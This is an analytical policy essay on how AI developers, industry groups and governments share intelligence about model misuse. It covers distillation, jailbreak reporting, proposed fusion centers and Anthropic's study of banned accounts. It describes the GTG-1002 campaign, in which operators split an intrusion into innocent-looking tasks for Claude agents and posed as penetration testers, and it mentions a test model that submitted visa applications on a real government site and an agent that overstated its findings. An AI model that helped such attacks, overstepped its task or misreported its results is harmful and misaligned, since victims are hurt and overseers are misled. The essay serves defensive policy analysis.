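Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (April 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation, citing people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The cooperation almost certainly exists, but it is much harder to find out whether it has stopped anybody. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Bloomberg also reported that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what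 the companies shared. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to remove that obstacle.

The White House has since promised, in a memo of 23 April, to tell American AI companies what it knows about foreign distillation campaigns, including the tactics and actors involved, and to help the companies coordinate with each other. The day before the memo, a House committee advanced a bill that would set up a voluntary, confidential way for developers to share such information with the government. If the bill passes, developers will have a second channel for much the same material.

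Account signals will not expose every distiller. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) suggested in September that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that buying third-party conversations was harder to deal with. A developer that buys records of other people's chats with a model does not need fake accounts, so it leaves its competitors few account signals to compare.

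### Lantern and the GIFCT database

Online platforms have more experience of sharing information about their users with competitors. The closest precedent is Lantern, a programme launched in November 2023 by the Tech Coalition, an industry body that fights online child sexual abuse. A participating company uploads "signals", such as the email address or username of an account that broke its child-safety rules, the hash of an image, or a web address. Other participants search their own services for these signals. A match is only a reason to investigate, and each company must decide under its own rules whether to act. In a pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared web addresses it had removed, and Meta used them to find and take down more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts.

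The Tech Coalition reports that participants had uploaded about 768,000 signals by the end of 2023 and added about 296,000 in 2024, when they also took action against roughly 100,000 accounts. The coalition has begun to bring in payment companies, which can see transactions that a social network cannot. AI developers could also widen their own channel by adding a kind of company that sees another part of the same crime.

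Lantern's totals don't show how often companies accused the wrong person. In 2021, before Lantern began, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's infection for a doctor, and Google flagged the pictures as abuse and closed his account. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. If Google had shared his details with other companies, he might have lost accounts there too. AI developers would often have weaker evidence, because possessing abuse images is a crime, whereas asking for code that scans a network usually isn't.

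The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. Members can check uploads against the database without sending each other the material, and each member decides what to do about a match. GIFCT reported about 300,000 hashes in 2020.

The Christchurch mosque attacks of March 2019 exposed a weakness in this method. People edited the gunman's video so many times that Facebook added more than 800 visually distinct versions to the database. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked 1.2 million copies at upload, but about 300,000 more appeared on the site before it removed them. A jailbreak is even easier to disguise, since anyone can reword a sentence. Developers therefore need to exchange the working text, preferably with an explanation of why it works, and that takes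 more trust than exchanging hashes.

Civil liberties groups have also complained for years that outsiders cannot inspect GIFCT's database. Footage documenting a war crime can look like propaganda, and if one company mislabels it, others may remove it without checking the context. GIFCT has responded with transparency reports and a human-rights assessment. The problem would be worse in a closed channel for AI misuse, because a user turned away by several AI companies might never learn that they had shared his details.

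### Objections to the developers' channel

The Frontier Model Forum's reporting compares poorly with Lantern's, because the Forum's progress update gives no count of the jailbreaks shared, accounts closed or mistakes made. In May the Forum called the first year's results promising and said that sharing had led to concrete improvements, but it did not describe any. The Forum's *Publications* page, whose latest item dates from 31 July 2026, lists no further progress update.

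The Forum has good reason to keep quiet about a jailbreak that still works, because details of such sensitive items might help attackers. That doesn't justify withholding how many jailbreaks members shared, how many of them worked on a second company's model, or how long the repairs took. Without such figures, we can't tell whether members use the channel every day or only occasionally, even if the Forum could argue that a total would mean little while the channel is new and carries few items. The Tech Coalition publishes figures for Lantern, whose participants deal with material that is illegal to possess.

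Others object to the small membership. When four companies launched the Forum in 2023, they welcomed participation from other organisations in an announcement on Anthropic's website. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and two years later the Forum still had six members. An attacker banned by all six can go to a seventh company that doesn't know about him. Smaller developers may need the warnings most, since they have fewer investigators.

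Supporters can point to the planned pilot with other frontier developers, and they are right that each new member is another possible source of leaks. As a compromise, the original members could share account signals and already-fixed jailbreaks with smaller companies, but keep unfixed jailbreaks among themselves. Some excluded companies may also be able to join the exchange proposed by the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had over 120 members by August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

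Open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, are harder to include. They cannot fix copies that people already have or see what those people ask, so they would have few account signals to share and could use many warnings only when training their next model. Admitting Chinese developers is harder still while Anthropic accuses three of them of attacking its services, because members could not discuss how to catch the suspects in a channel that includes them. But a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon also endangers people in China, and governments could pass on that kind of warning even if the companies don't trust each other.

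The companies' motives for the distillation work are also open to question. Bloomberg reported that American AI companies feared imitators would undercut their prices and take their customers, and that US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation cost billions of dollars in annual profit. Anthropic used its account of the attacks to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips. Just Security observed that in the spring of 2026 the public debate still relied on disclosures by the companies whose models had been copied.

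The danger can be real even if developers have a commercial motive for addressing it. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the published text of the June testimony, Meserole (2026) argues that when developers openly release illicitly distilled models, attackers of all kinds can use them without safeguards. Banks also protect their profits through their ISAC, and people don't trust its warnings any less for that.

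Developers that readily cooperate against distillation may not do so when the victims are other people. Distillation harms the developers themselves, so they have the same reason to cooperate as banks facing a common thief. When a customer uses a model to defraud a pensioner, the developer loses almost nothing, and sharing the case means admitting to competitors that its product helped.

The channel does not include victims or the people who defend them, and warning a third party is not among its nine permitted uses. If Google learned from Anthropic that a user had been asking about a particular hospital's network, the published list would not clearly allow Google to tell the hospital. Anthropic could still warn the hospital using its own records, and in an obvious emergency it presumably would.

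The Forum wants its channel to work alongside existing ones, so the first developer to find evidence about a target could send that evidence to the relevant ISAC. But the developer would have to recognise the target, which might appear in the conversation only as an internet address or a make of pump. The ISAC's analysts would then need someone to answer their questions, and the rest of the evidence might be spread across six companies that had promised each other confidentiality.

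## The case for a government-led body joining AI developers and defenders

An ISAC circulates warnings among defenders, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets six AI developers compare what they see. Neither gives developers regular access to what intelligence agencies know about the people who misuse models. Supporters of a government-led body want it to share that knowledge, and they think only government can do so because only government can decide who may see its classified information.

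### What each side lacks

Suppose an American intelligence agency learns from an informant that a foreign military hacking unit pays for AI services through a small design firm in a third country. The agency can't publish the firm's name without endangering the informant. An AI developer has forty accounts registered to the firm, and the people using them ask how a certain brand of router checks its software updates. Engineers ask such questions every day, so the developer has no reason to investigate. The internet providers that use the router have noticed nothing because nobody has attacked them yet.

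If the agency could give the firm's name to a developer's employee with a security clearance, the developer could find the accounts and see that all of them were being used to study the same router. The manufacturer could then look for the flaw, and the internet providers could watch for intruders, without anyone telling them about the informant.

Information has to move in both directions for such a body to work. Hersman argues that companies need the government's intelligence to design safeguards against what attackers attempt, and that agencies need regular reports from companies about suspicious behaviour on their platforms, with sensitive details removed. OpenAI's request for a real-time hub rests on a similar idea. An agency can already call a developer, and a developer can call the FBI, but in the router case neither would have known there was a reason to call.

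### Hersman's AI threat fusion center

In July 2026, Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the AI governance think tank GovAI, proposed a permanent center where frontier AI companies and national security agencies would pool what they know. Technical staff from the National Security Agency (NSA) and analysts from the CIA would work with the companies' experts, and companies and government would govern the center together. Hersman previously directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction.

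Hersman doesn't list banks, hospitals or utilities among the center's members. She leaves them to the ISACs, with which the center would coordinate closely. The center would therefore connect developers with the people who know most about attackers, but someone else would have to warn most of the people under attack.

The center's staff would exchange sensitive data every day and combine it into assessments of particular threats. They would test frontier models using classified knowledge of what attackers want, which outside testers don't have. Companies would have a regular place to report signs of dangerous use. The staff would also judge whether publishing particular research might help attackers, and would pass on warnings in a crisis. Hersman would start with biological threats, because companies and government have no established channel for those.

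Much of the proposal concerns how to handle classified information. Granting security clearances to private-sector employees is slow, and Hersman expects the cleared group to remain small and limited to US citizens. A core of cleared experts would do most of the work. Other people could receive a one-time briefing on a single matter, and the most sensitive subjects would stay in separate compartments. For everyone else, the center's analysts would write reports with a "tear line", putting the secret part above the line and a less sensitive version below it that people without clearances could read. In the router case, the lower part might include the router and the suspected weakness but not the firm.

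Tear lines matter more at AI companies than at most others because many of their researchers are foreign citizens. The engineer who maintains a model's filters may have to change them without knowing why. That can work if the engineer is told to block a specific request, but it is much harder if the engineer must also decide which similar requests to block.

Companies would supply patterns of suspicious behaviour, dangerous prompts and the models' answers, findings about what models can do, and evidence of foreign targeting. Hersman would exclude identifiable user logs and proprietary information. She also wants a firewall that stops officials from using the material to punish companies or prosecute people, and legal protection for companies that take part in good faith. She bases her proposal on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines information from several agencies under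 rules set out in law.

Hersman cites several related proposals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wants the government to designate a "federal fusion point for AI risk information" and to keep a reserve of pre-vetted experts whom officials could call on. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argues for giving frontier developers national-security intelligence. *Prepared not Paralyzed*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends more information sharing with the AI industry. All three proposals favor more information sharing, but not all of them require a new institution. For example, the government could designate an existing office as the fusion point. Hersman wants a new institution because she thinks existing bodies lack the necessary legal authority, secure computers and cleared staff.

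### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Hersman's main evidence is a dispute over two versions of what was then Anthropic's strongest model. Anthropic had given selected cyber defenders access to one version, Mythos 5, and had released the other, Fable 5, to the public with more safeguards.

On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived and including Anthropic's own employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that officials had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not tell which users were American.

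The government's reasons are known mainly from Anthropic. Officials cited national security authorities but gave no details of their concern in the letter, and Anthropic understood them to believe that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* mentions only "security worries". An official might understandably have acted quickly, because Anthropic had considered Mythos's hacking abilities too dangerous for an ordinary release, and a method that removed Fable's safeguards could have made those abilities available to anyone.

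Anthropic thought the finding was trivial. It had received verbal evidence of the technique, which it described as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. It added that every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to such narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

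Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went because they had no shared facts.

She is right that a common set of facts would have helped. If government and company experts had reviewed the same transcript, they could probably have found out within a day whether other models could find the same flaws. If officials had further, classified reasons for concern, they would have needed to discuss them with people at Anthropic who had security clearances.

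The episode is weaker evidence for a new institution. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and that working relationship did not prevent the dispute. Anthropic and the government also disagreed about more than facts. Anthropic accepts that people will find narrow jailbreaks and relies on monitoring to catch those who use them, while officials may have thought any known bypass of such a model's safeguards was unacceptable. A fusion center could establish what a jailbreak does, but Congress or the president would still have to decide how much risk justifies withdrawing a model and who makes that decision.

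As far as Anthropic's account goes, the dispute also did not involve a known attacker. Somebody had shown the government a possible jailbreak, and the developer needed to see it. An agreed procedure for passing on such reports would have met most of that need without any exchange of intelligence about foreign hackers.

### What the US government has built

The government has ordered or started three bodies of its own that deal with AI and security, but each handles different information.

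| Body | Who belongs | What goes in | What comes out | Does it cover misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC, ordered in July 2025 | AI companies and government; details undecided in February 2026 | Threats, incidents and weaknesses linked to AI | Briefings for government and alerts for infrastructure operators | Probably, if it leads to a cyber attack |
| Gold Eagle clearinghouse, launched in July 2026 | Treasury, CISA, the Pentagon, and software, AI and infrastructure companies that officials have not named | Software flaws found with AI | Checked and ranked flaws, and news of patches | No |
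| Super Intelligence Force, launched in October 2026 | Senior officials, who work with AI companies | Planned reports of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues | Early warning for the government | In part |

The AI-ISAC comes closest to a body that joins developers and defenders. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's CAISI and the White House cyber office to create it to share AI threat information with every critical infrastructure sector. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. AI companies would probably share information with each other and brief the government, which could then alert businesses to new phishing methods, autonomous malware or weaknesses in models.

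On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cyber-security, said a draft memo with several options was still circulating among agencies, but he had no completion date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials were trying to balance government and industry leadership and to avoid duplicating private groups' work. Andersen also wanted to get the design right so that industry would not feel it needed "a separate, parallel group" later.

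Six months after he spoke, the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for its own exchange. Hersman's July article doesn't mention the AI-ISAC among the organisations her center should work with. Both facts suggest that the AI-ISAC had not yet become the place where the industry expected to share threats.

The clearinghouse took much less time to set up. Trump ordered it on 2 June, and the White House (2026) announced on 14 July that the clearinghouse was already receiving reports. The Treasury runs it with CISA and the Pentagon. A company that uses an AI model to find a software flaw can report it through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Automated tools remove duplicates and help rank the reports. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes, and the clearinghouse notifies the software's makers and users.

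The White House would not tell reporters which companies take part, according to Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). Claims Journal reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said developers of open-source AI models were among them but did not name any. Officials also had not explained how long participants would keep a finding to themselves, or whether a software company could tell its customers about a flaw in the meantime, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026).

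Gold Eagle handles software flaws but does not handle reports about malicious users. The law firm Wiley Rein advises companies in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) to keep reporting active cyber incidents through existing channels. If an AI developer saw a user discover an unknown flaw in a router, it could presumably submit the flaw to Gold Eagle, but it would have to report the user elsewhere.

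Supporters of a new body can fairly cite the clearinghouse as proof that government can build one in six weeks. The work went quickly partly because VINCE and people who knew how to run it were already in place, which is the usual argument for extending an existing channel.

Trump announced the third body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, naming it after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and one of the vice chairs, will build a system through which AI developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks, according to *White House’s AI task force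 gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The study will cover cyber-security, biosecurity and the control of models. The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI.

Its plans have since moved closer to what supporters of a joint body want. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 12 November members discussed standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cyber-security information. They also discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. If both plans go ahead, the same officials could receive a developer's record of an attacker's requests and a bank's record of the break-in, and could notice that both relate to the same attack.

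That would still be incident reporting unless the officials also send warnings back. Companies' commitments so far concern their own conduct. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in early December to form teams that monitor model safety and to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The pledges are voluntary, and Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the six.

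CISA, the agency with the closest ties to infrastructure operators, is missing from the task force's public plans. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) described it as "nowhere to be seen" at the launch. A November follow-up, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), reported that experts think the group could have trouble working with those operators without CISA.

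But CISA still takes part in the government's wider work. On 16 October, it joined the NSA and the standards agency NIST in publishing voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The practices describe channels developers can use to report incidents and near misses to all three agencies. They focus on agents that overstep their controls without instruction, so they largely don't cover attacks in which a person directs the agent.

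### AI as a critical infrastructure sector

In August 2026, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed another route, in which the government would designate AI as critical infrastructure, alongside the sixteen existing sectors, and put CISA in charge of protecting it. The group's definition includes frontier models, the data centers that run them, AI chips and the systems used to test models. Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the report with Terrence Kelly, told Johnson that CISA was the best choice because it already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that affect several at once.

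Designated sectors get priority when agencies divide limited resources. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, said companies can also receive federal help, often free, including incident response, security software and tailored real-time threat intelligence. Designation would therefore give AI developers some of the government information that OpenAI has asked for, and a stronger claim to seats on the councils where sectors meet government, such as those under ANCHOR-CI.

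The proposal mainly treats AI companies as possible victims. Maksimov worries about physical and cyber attacks on the data centers and other systems that support American AI, and about failures that spread to the industries relying on it. A designation would help a developer facing attempts to steal its model, but it would not by itself settle what the developer should do about a customer using the model to attack a bank. CISA could take up that question once it had brought the sector's companies together.

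Hayden expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure eventually, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. He also expects agencies to fight over which of them should lead. The choice would matter because developers would probably send their first reports to whichever agency they already dealt with.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain divides the work between two public bodies. The AI Security Institute, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models and studies how people might misuse them. It helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. The government set up the institute without legal powers over developers, so its access to models has depended on their cooperation. The National Cyber Security Centre warns organisations about attacks and helps them respond. It is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency,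 so its staff can see secret intelligence, and they also publish advice for ordinary companies. Britain already has half of what Hersman wants, a public-facing team inside an intelligence agency.

The European Union relies more on law. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, while ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency, and national response teams deal with cyber attacks. The AI Act requires the developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that bans an attacker before anyone comes to harm may not have to report the attempt, although a warning would be most useful at that point. The Commission can also fine developers, which gives them a reason to be careful about volunteering suspicions.

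Neither system merges AI oversight with cyber defence, and both still need someone to pass a developer's warning from one body to the other. Hersman would link her center to foreign partners through a network because she thinks a fully joint institution would take too long to negotiate.

### Overlap among the new bodies

Critics of Gold Eagle have argued against adding institutions. Alex Stamos, a security executive, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that Congress had given this kind of work to CISA and that the government should restaff the agency and rebuild its relationships. Other experts doubted that the Treasury had the expertise to lead, or that Carnegie Mellon had enough analysts for the expected volume of reports. Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on how researchers disclose flaws, warned that a single store of unpatched vulnerabilities would attract hackers. A fusion center's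 collection of jailbreaks and dangerous prompts would attract them too.

CISA has replied that Gold Eagle supplements existing private and community efforts, according to GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Hersman similarly says her center would "fill gaps" in the sharing of classified information and leave the rest alone. This is a reasonable answer as far as the agencies are concerned, since software flaws, incident reports and secret intelligence need different handling.

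It is less convincing for a developer with a single case. Suppose a user jailbreaks a model, finds an unknown flaw in a pump controller and asks about one city's water system, and the payment details point to a foreign government. The developer should report the flaw to Gold Eagle, the jailbreak to Michael's reporting system and the Frontier Model Forum, the target to the water sector's ISAC, and the foreign link to the fusion center. Dan Lorenc, who runs a software security company, expects that people who find vulnerabilities will need "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". If one office took the whole misuse case and sent each part to the right place, the developer would not have to work out whom to tell while the attacker is still active.

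CISA would be the natural home for such an office, but it has lost more than a thousand employees, including experts in AI security, as Cybersecurity Dive reported after the June order. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cites two sources who said in May that CISA was taking a back seat in the response to Mythos. Andersen insisted that the agency was ready to play a leading role, but its losses make it hard to rely on CISA alone.

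### Company distrust after June 2026

The government acted against Fable after being shown one possible jailbreak, so if a developer finds a worse one, its lawyers may prefer that the company fix it quietly. The task force's leaders have since told AI companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". This warning may bring in more formal reports, but it is unlikely to encourage an investigator to share a half-formed suspicion.

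Hersman proposes her firewall partly for this reason. It might not have protected Anthropic, because officials could have described the June directive as a security precaution rather than a punishment. But no president would accept a stricter firewall that forbade government experts to act if they learned through the center that a released model was helping people build weapons.

A narrower promise might be more credible. Officials could agree to show a company the evidence first and give it a fixed time to respond, unless serious harm was imminent. Anthropic might accept something like this, since it said in June that government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair, transparent process grounded in technical facts. Congress would probably have to write the promise into law to reassure the other companies, because a later administration could abandon a policy.

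The companies have kept working with the government despite the events of June. Anthropic was among those that agreed to the December deadlines, and in October it reported to the government that a model it was testing had submitted incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. Distrust may still affect what companies volunteer when no one would otherwise find out, and a fusion center would depend on that kind of information.

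### The risk of surveillance

People tell AI models about their health, their politics and their quarrels at work. A body that receives suspicious conversations from several developers and includes the NSA and the CIA could let intelligence agencies read them without a court order. Developers also keep some of this material for security reasons. With Fable, for example, Anthropic introduced a requirement to keep customer data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

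Hersman anticipates the objection and would exclude identifiable user logs and keep the center separate from foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement. These are substantial limits, but they conflict with some of the center's purposes. The prompts themselves can identify a person, for example by mentioning an employer or including a pasted letter. In the router case, the agency and the developer could connect their information only because both had the firm's name. If the center never handles names, it can study attack methods but will often fail to recognise an attacker.

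One solution is to send names only from the agency to the developer. The agency provides a list of suspect firms or payment details, and the developer searches its own records and reports what the matching accounts were doing, without handing over the conversations. To identify anyone further, the government would have to use the ordinary legal process. This keeps most users' data inside the company, but if the agency's suspicion is mistaken, an innocent customer could lose an account for a reason that is classified.

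Earlier fusion centers show the risks of this approach. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, states and cities set up dozens of them with federal support to share information about terrorism. In 2012 a bipartisan Senate investigation found that their reports were often poor and late, that most had nothing to do with terrorism, and that some endangered civil liberties. The National Counterterrorism Center, the model for Hersman's proposal, has a mixed record on privacy. Its staff had to remove information about Americans with no known link to terrorism within 180 days until 2012, when the attorney general approved rules that let them keep it for up to five years.

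Supporters can reply that secrecy is worse without a formal body. Developers already pass information to government informally, and nobody outside can check what they send or what officials do with it. A center created by law could have an inspector general, fixed deletion dates and published counts of the accounts it examined. These safeguards would protect Americans most, though much of the information would concern people in other countries, who have fewer rights under US surveillance law and no vote on the rules.

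## Whether evidence of model misuse fits cyber-security's formats

Somebody has to put a developer's warning into a form that recipients can use, whichever body receives it. Supporters of existing channels expect little difficulty, because attackers who use AI models still rely on servers and techniques that a STIX file can describe. But if a STIX file can't record the most important things a developer knows, AI misuse may need a new format, and possibly a channel whose members know how to use it.

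### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the investigators' employer, Anthropic, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The investigators summarised what each account had done, picked out the attack methods and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, then the current version. ATT&CK groups its techniques under tactics, which are the goals an attacker has at each stage, such as scouting a target or stealing data. The investigators recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Between them, the accounts had used Claude for all fourteen tactics.

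Most attackers wanted help before the break-in. Of the 832 accounts, 574 used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malware, and about 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 used it to spread from one computer to others inside a victim's network (lateral movement).

All 13,873 observations fitted existing ATT&CK categories. This supports using existing channels, but less strongly than it first appears to, because the investigators chose accounts they knew enough about to map and counted only what they could express as a technique. They probably left out the cases that were hardest to describe. For example, the sample might not include a user who asked a few worrying questions about a pump controller. The study therefore shows that ATT&CK can describe a great deal of misuse, but not how much it misses.

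Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero for any one factor makes the risk zero. Adding the points lets Anthropic give a high score to someone who has built working malware but has no known victim yet. But the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

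The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations with less effort. That may well be true, but Anthropic selected the accounts, designed the score and did the scoring. The investigators acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Getting better at spotting attackers already inside networks would make the company's sample look more dangerous even if the attackers had not changed.

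How well ATT&CK techniques predict the risk score matters more for the choice of format than the trend does. The number of techniques an account used predicted its score poorly. The correlation was 0.27, so the number of techniques explains about 7% of the variation in scores. Some individual techniques were more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. Techniques such as logging in to other machines remotely and extracting stored passwords were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole sample.

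An ISAC that received only a list of technique numbers could therefore roughly tell which cases were urgent. However, the link between techniques and urgency may be partly circular, because the score rises with the model's contribution, and a model that works inside a victim's network contributes more than one that tidies up code.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The highest-risk attacker in the study was GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

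The group had built a software framework around Claude. After an operator entered a target, the framework divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked like routine technical work. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. Claude ran freely available hacking tools, and the results of each job determined what the framework requested next.

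In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, breaking in and exploring the network. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work in the campaign, and that at its peak the AI carried out several operations a second.

People were still essential. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people had to build the framework and that this was the hardest part. The operators also had to check Claude's findings, because it exaggerated them and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and a catalogue entry that only marked the attack as autonomous would leave out much of what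 happened.

In the June study, GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, while the median account had used 16 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had profiles like GTG-1002's, and several low-risk accounts had used more than 30 techniques, yet GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru and colleagues attributed the score to orchestration, meaning that an agent linked the steps and made decisions along the way. Version 18 of ATT&CK had no technique number for orchestration.

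This is one case, and the score alone doesn't prove the investigators' explanation. GTG-1002 would have scored highly anyway, since Anthropic thought it worked for a state and it had broken into government systems. But the explanation is sensible, because Klein estimates that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people.

### What a standard record keeps and loses

MITRE ATT&CK's record of the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, lists 26 techniques, with a sentence on how the group used each one. They include scanning for vulnerabilities, exploiting a web-facing application and taking login credentials from configuration files. A security team can check whether it would notice each technique.

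MITRE's list lacks three techniques that Guru and colleagues mention: logging in remotely over SSH, exploiting remote services, and packing up stolen data before sending it out. MITRE cites Anthropic's public announcement, whereas Guru and colleagues had the company's internal records, which probably explains the difference. A better format would not have helped, because MITRE couldn't record what Anthropic had not published.

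The machine-readable file, MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, is a flat list of the techniques the group used. Each technique has the same score of 1, and there is no field for order, speed or autonomy. Readers can learn from the comments that the group's servers coordinated several tools at once and that Claude collected data without human direction, but a program that sorts attacks by technique number will miss this.

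That file is mainly for colouring in a chart of ATT&CK techniques, so it isn't a fair test of what the standards can hold. A full STIX record could include much more.

| What the developer knows | Where it would go in a STIX record | What the record would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of the attacker's servers | Indicators, with dates | Little, until the attacker moves |
| Scanning, password theft and copying of data | Links to ATT&CK techniques | Which steps the model carried out, unless the sender adds a note |
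| The order of the steps | An Attack Flow diagram | Little, if the sender draws one |
| Several operations a second | Counts with start and end times | An explanation of why the speed matters |
| An agent chose most of the steps and people approved a few | Free text | A standard term that others can search for |
| The story that persuaded Claude to help | Free text | The exact wording, if the sender withholds it |

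Attack Flow is an extension of STIX that shows how an attacker combined techniques and in what order. It comes from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, whose *Updates from CTID* (2025) describes plans to add new tools to it.

A careful sender could fit nearly everything about GTG-1002 into a STIX record, but the most distinctive part would be prose. That is a loss when a recipient has thousands of records and uses software to select which ones an analyst will read, because GTG-1002 would look like any other mid-sized intrusion when sorted by technique.

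STIX has a standard field for an attacker's sophistication, with values from "none" to "strategic". In the June study, technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score. If other companies find the same, analysts who rely on the STIX field will underestimate unskilled attackers with good AI agents.

How much the loss matters depends on the recipient. A bank needs to detect password theft whether a person or an agent is responsible. If the bank knew an agent was responsible, it might lock suspicious accounts automatically, since an agent could be deep inside the network before an analyst answered the first alert. But the bank could use the rest of the warning without that information.

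An investigator at another AI developer mainly needs the information that has no standard form. GTG-1002's individual requests looked innocent, so a list of techniques would not help the investigator much in finding a similar group among the developer's own users. The investigator would want to know how the framework divided the work, what pattern of requests it produced and what the operators told Claude. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum could exchange that information in a few pages of prose, and they have little need for a format designed to reach thousands of machines.

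### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish

When Anthropic announced the GTG-1002 campaign in November 2025, it published no indicators. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the announcement contained no actionable intelligence and that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that defenders had not received a single indicator. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* was more favourable because its analysts thought only AI companies can see enough of this kind of misuse, but they also thought Anthropic should have mapped the attack to a framework such as ATT&CK.

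Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that had sharing agreements with it. The case had therefore produced evidence in the usual form, but Anthropic had decided not to publish it. Defenders without an agreement could not judge the quality of the indicators or use them to search for the attackers.

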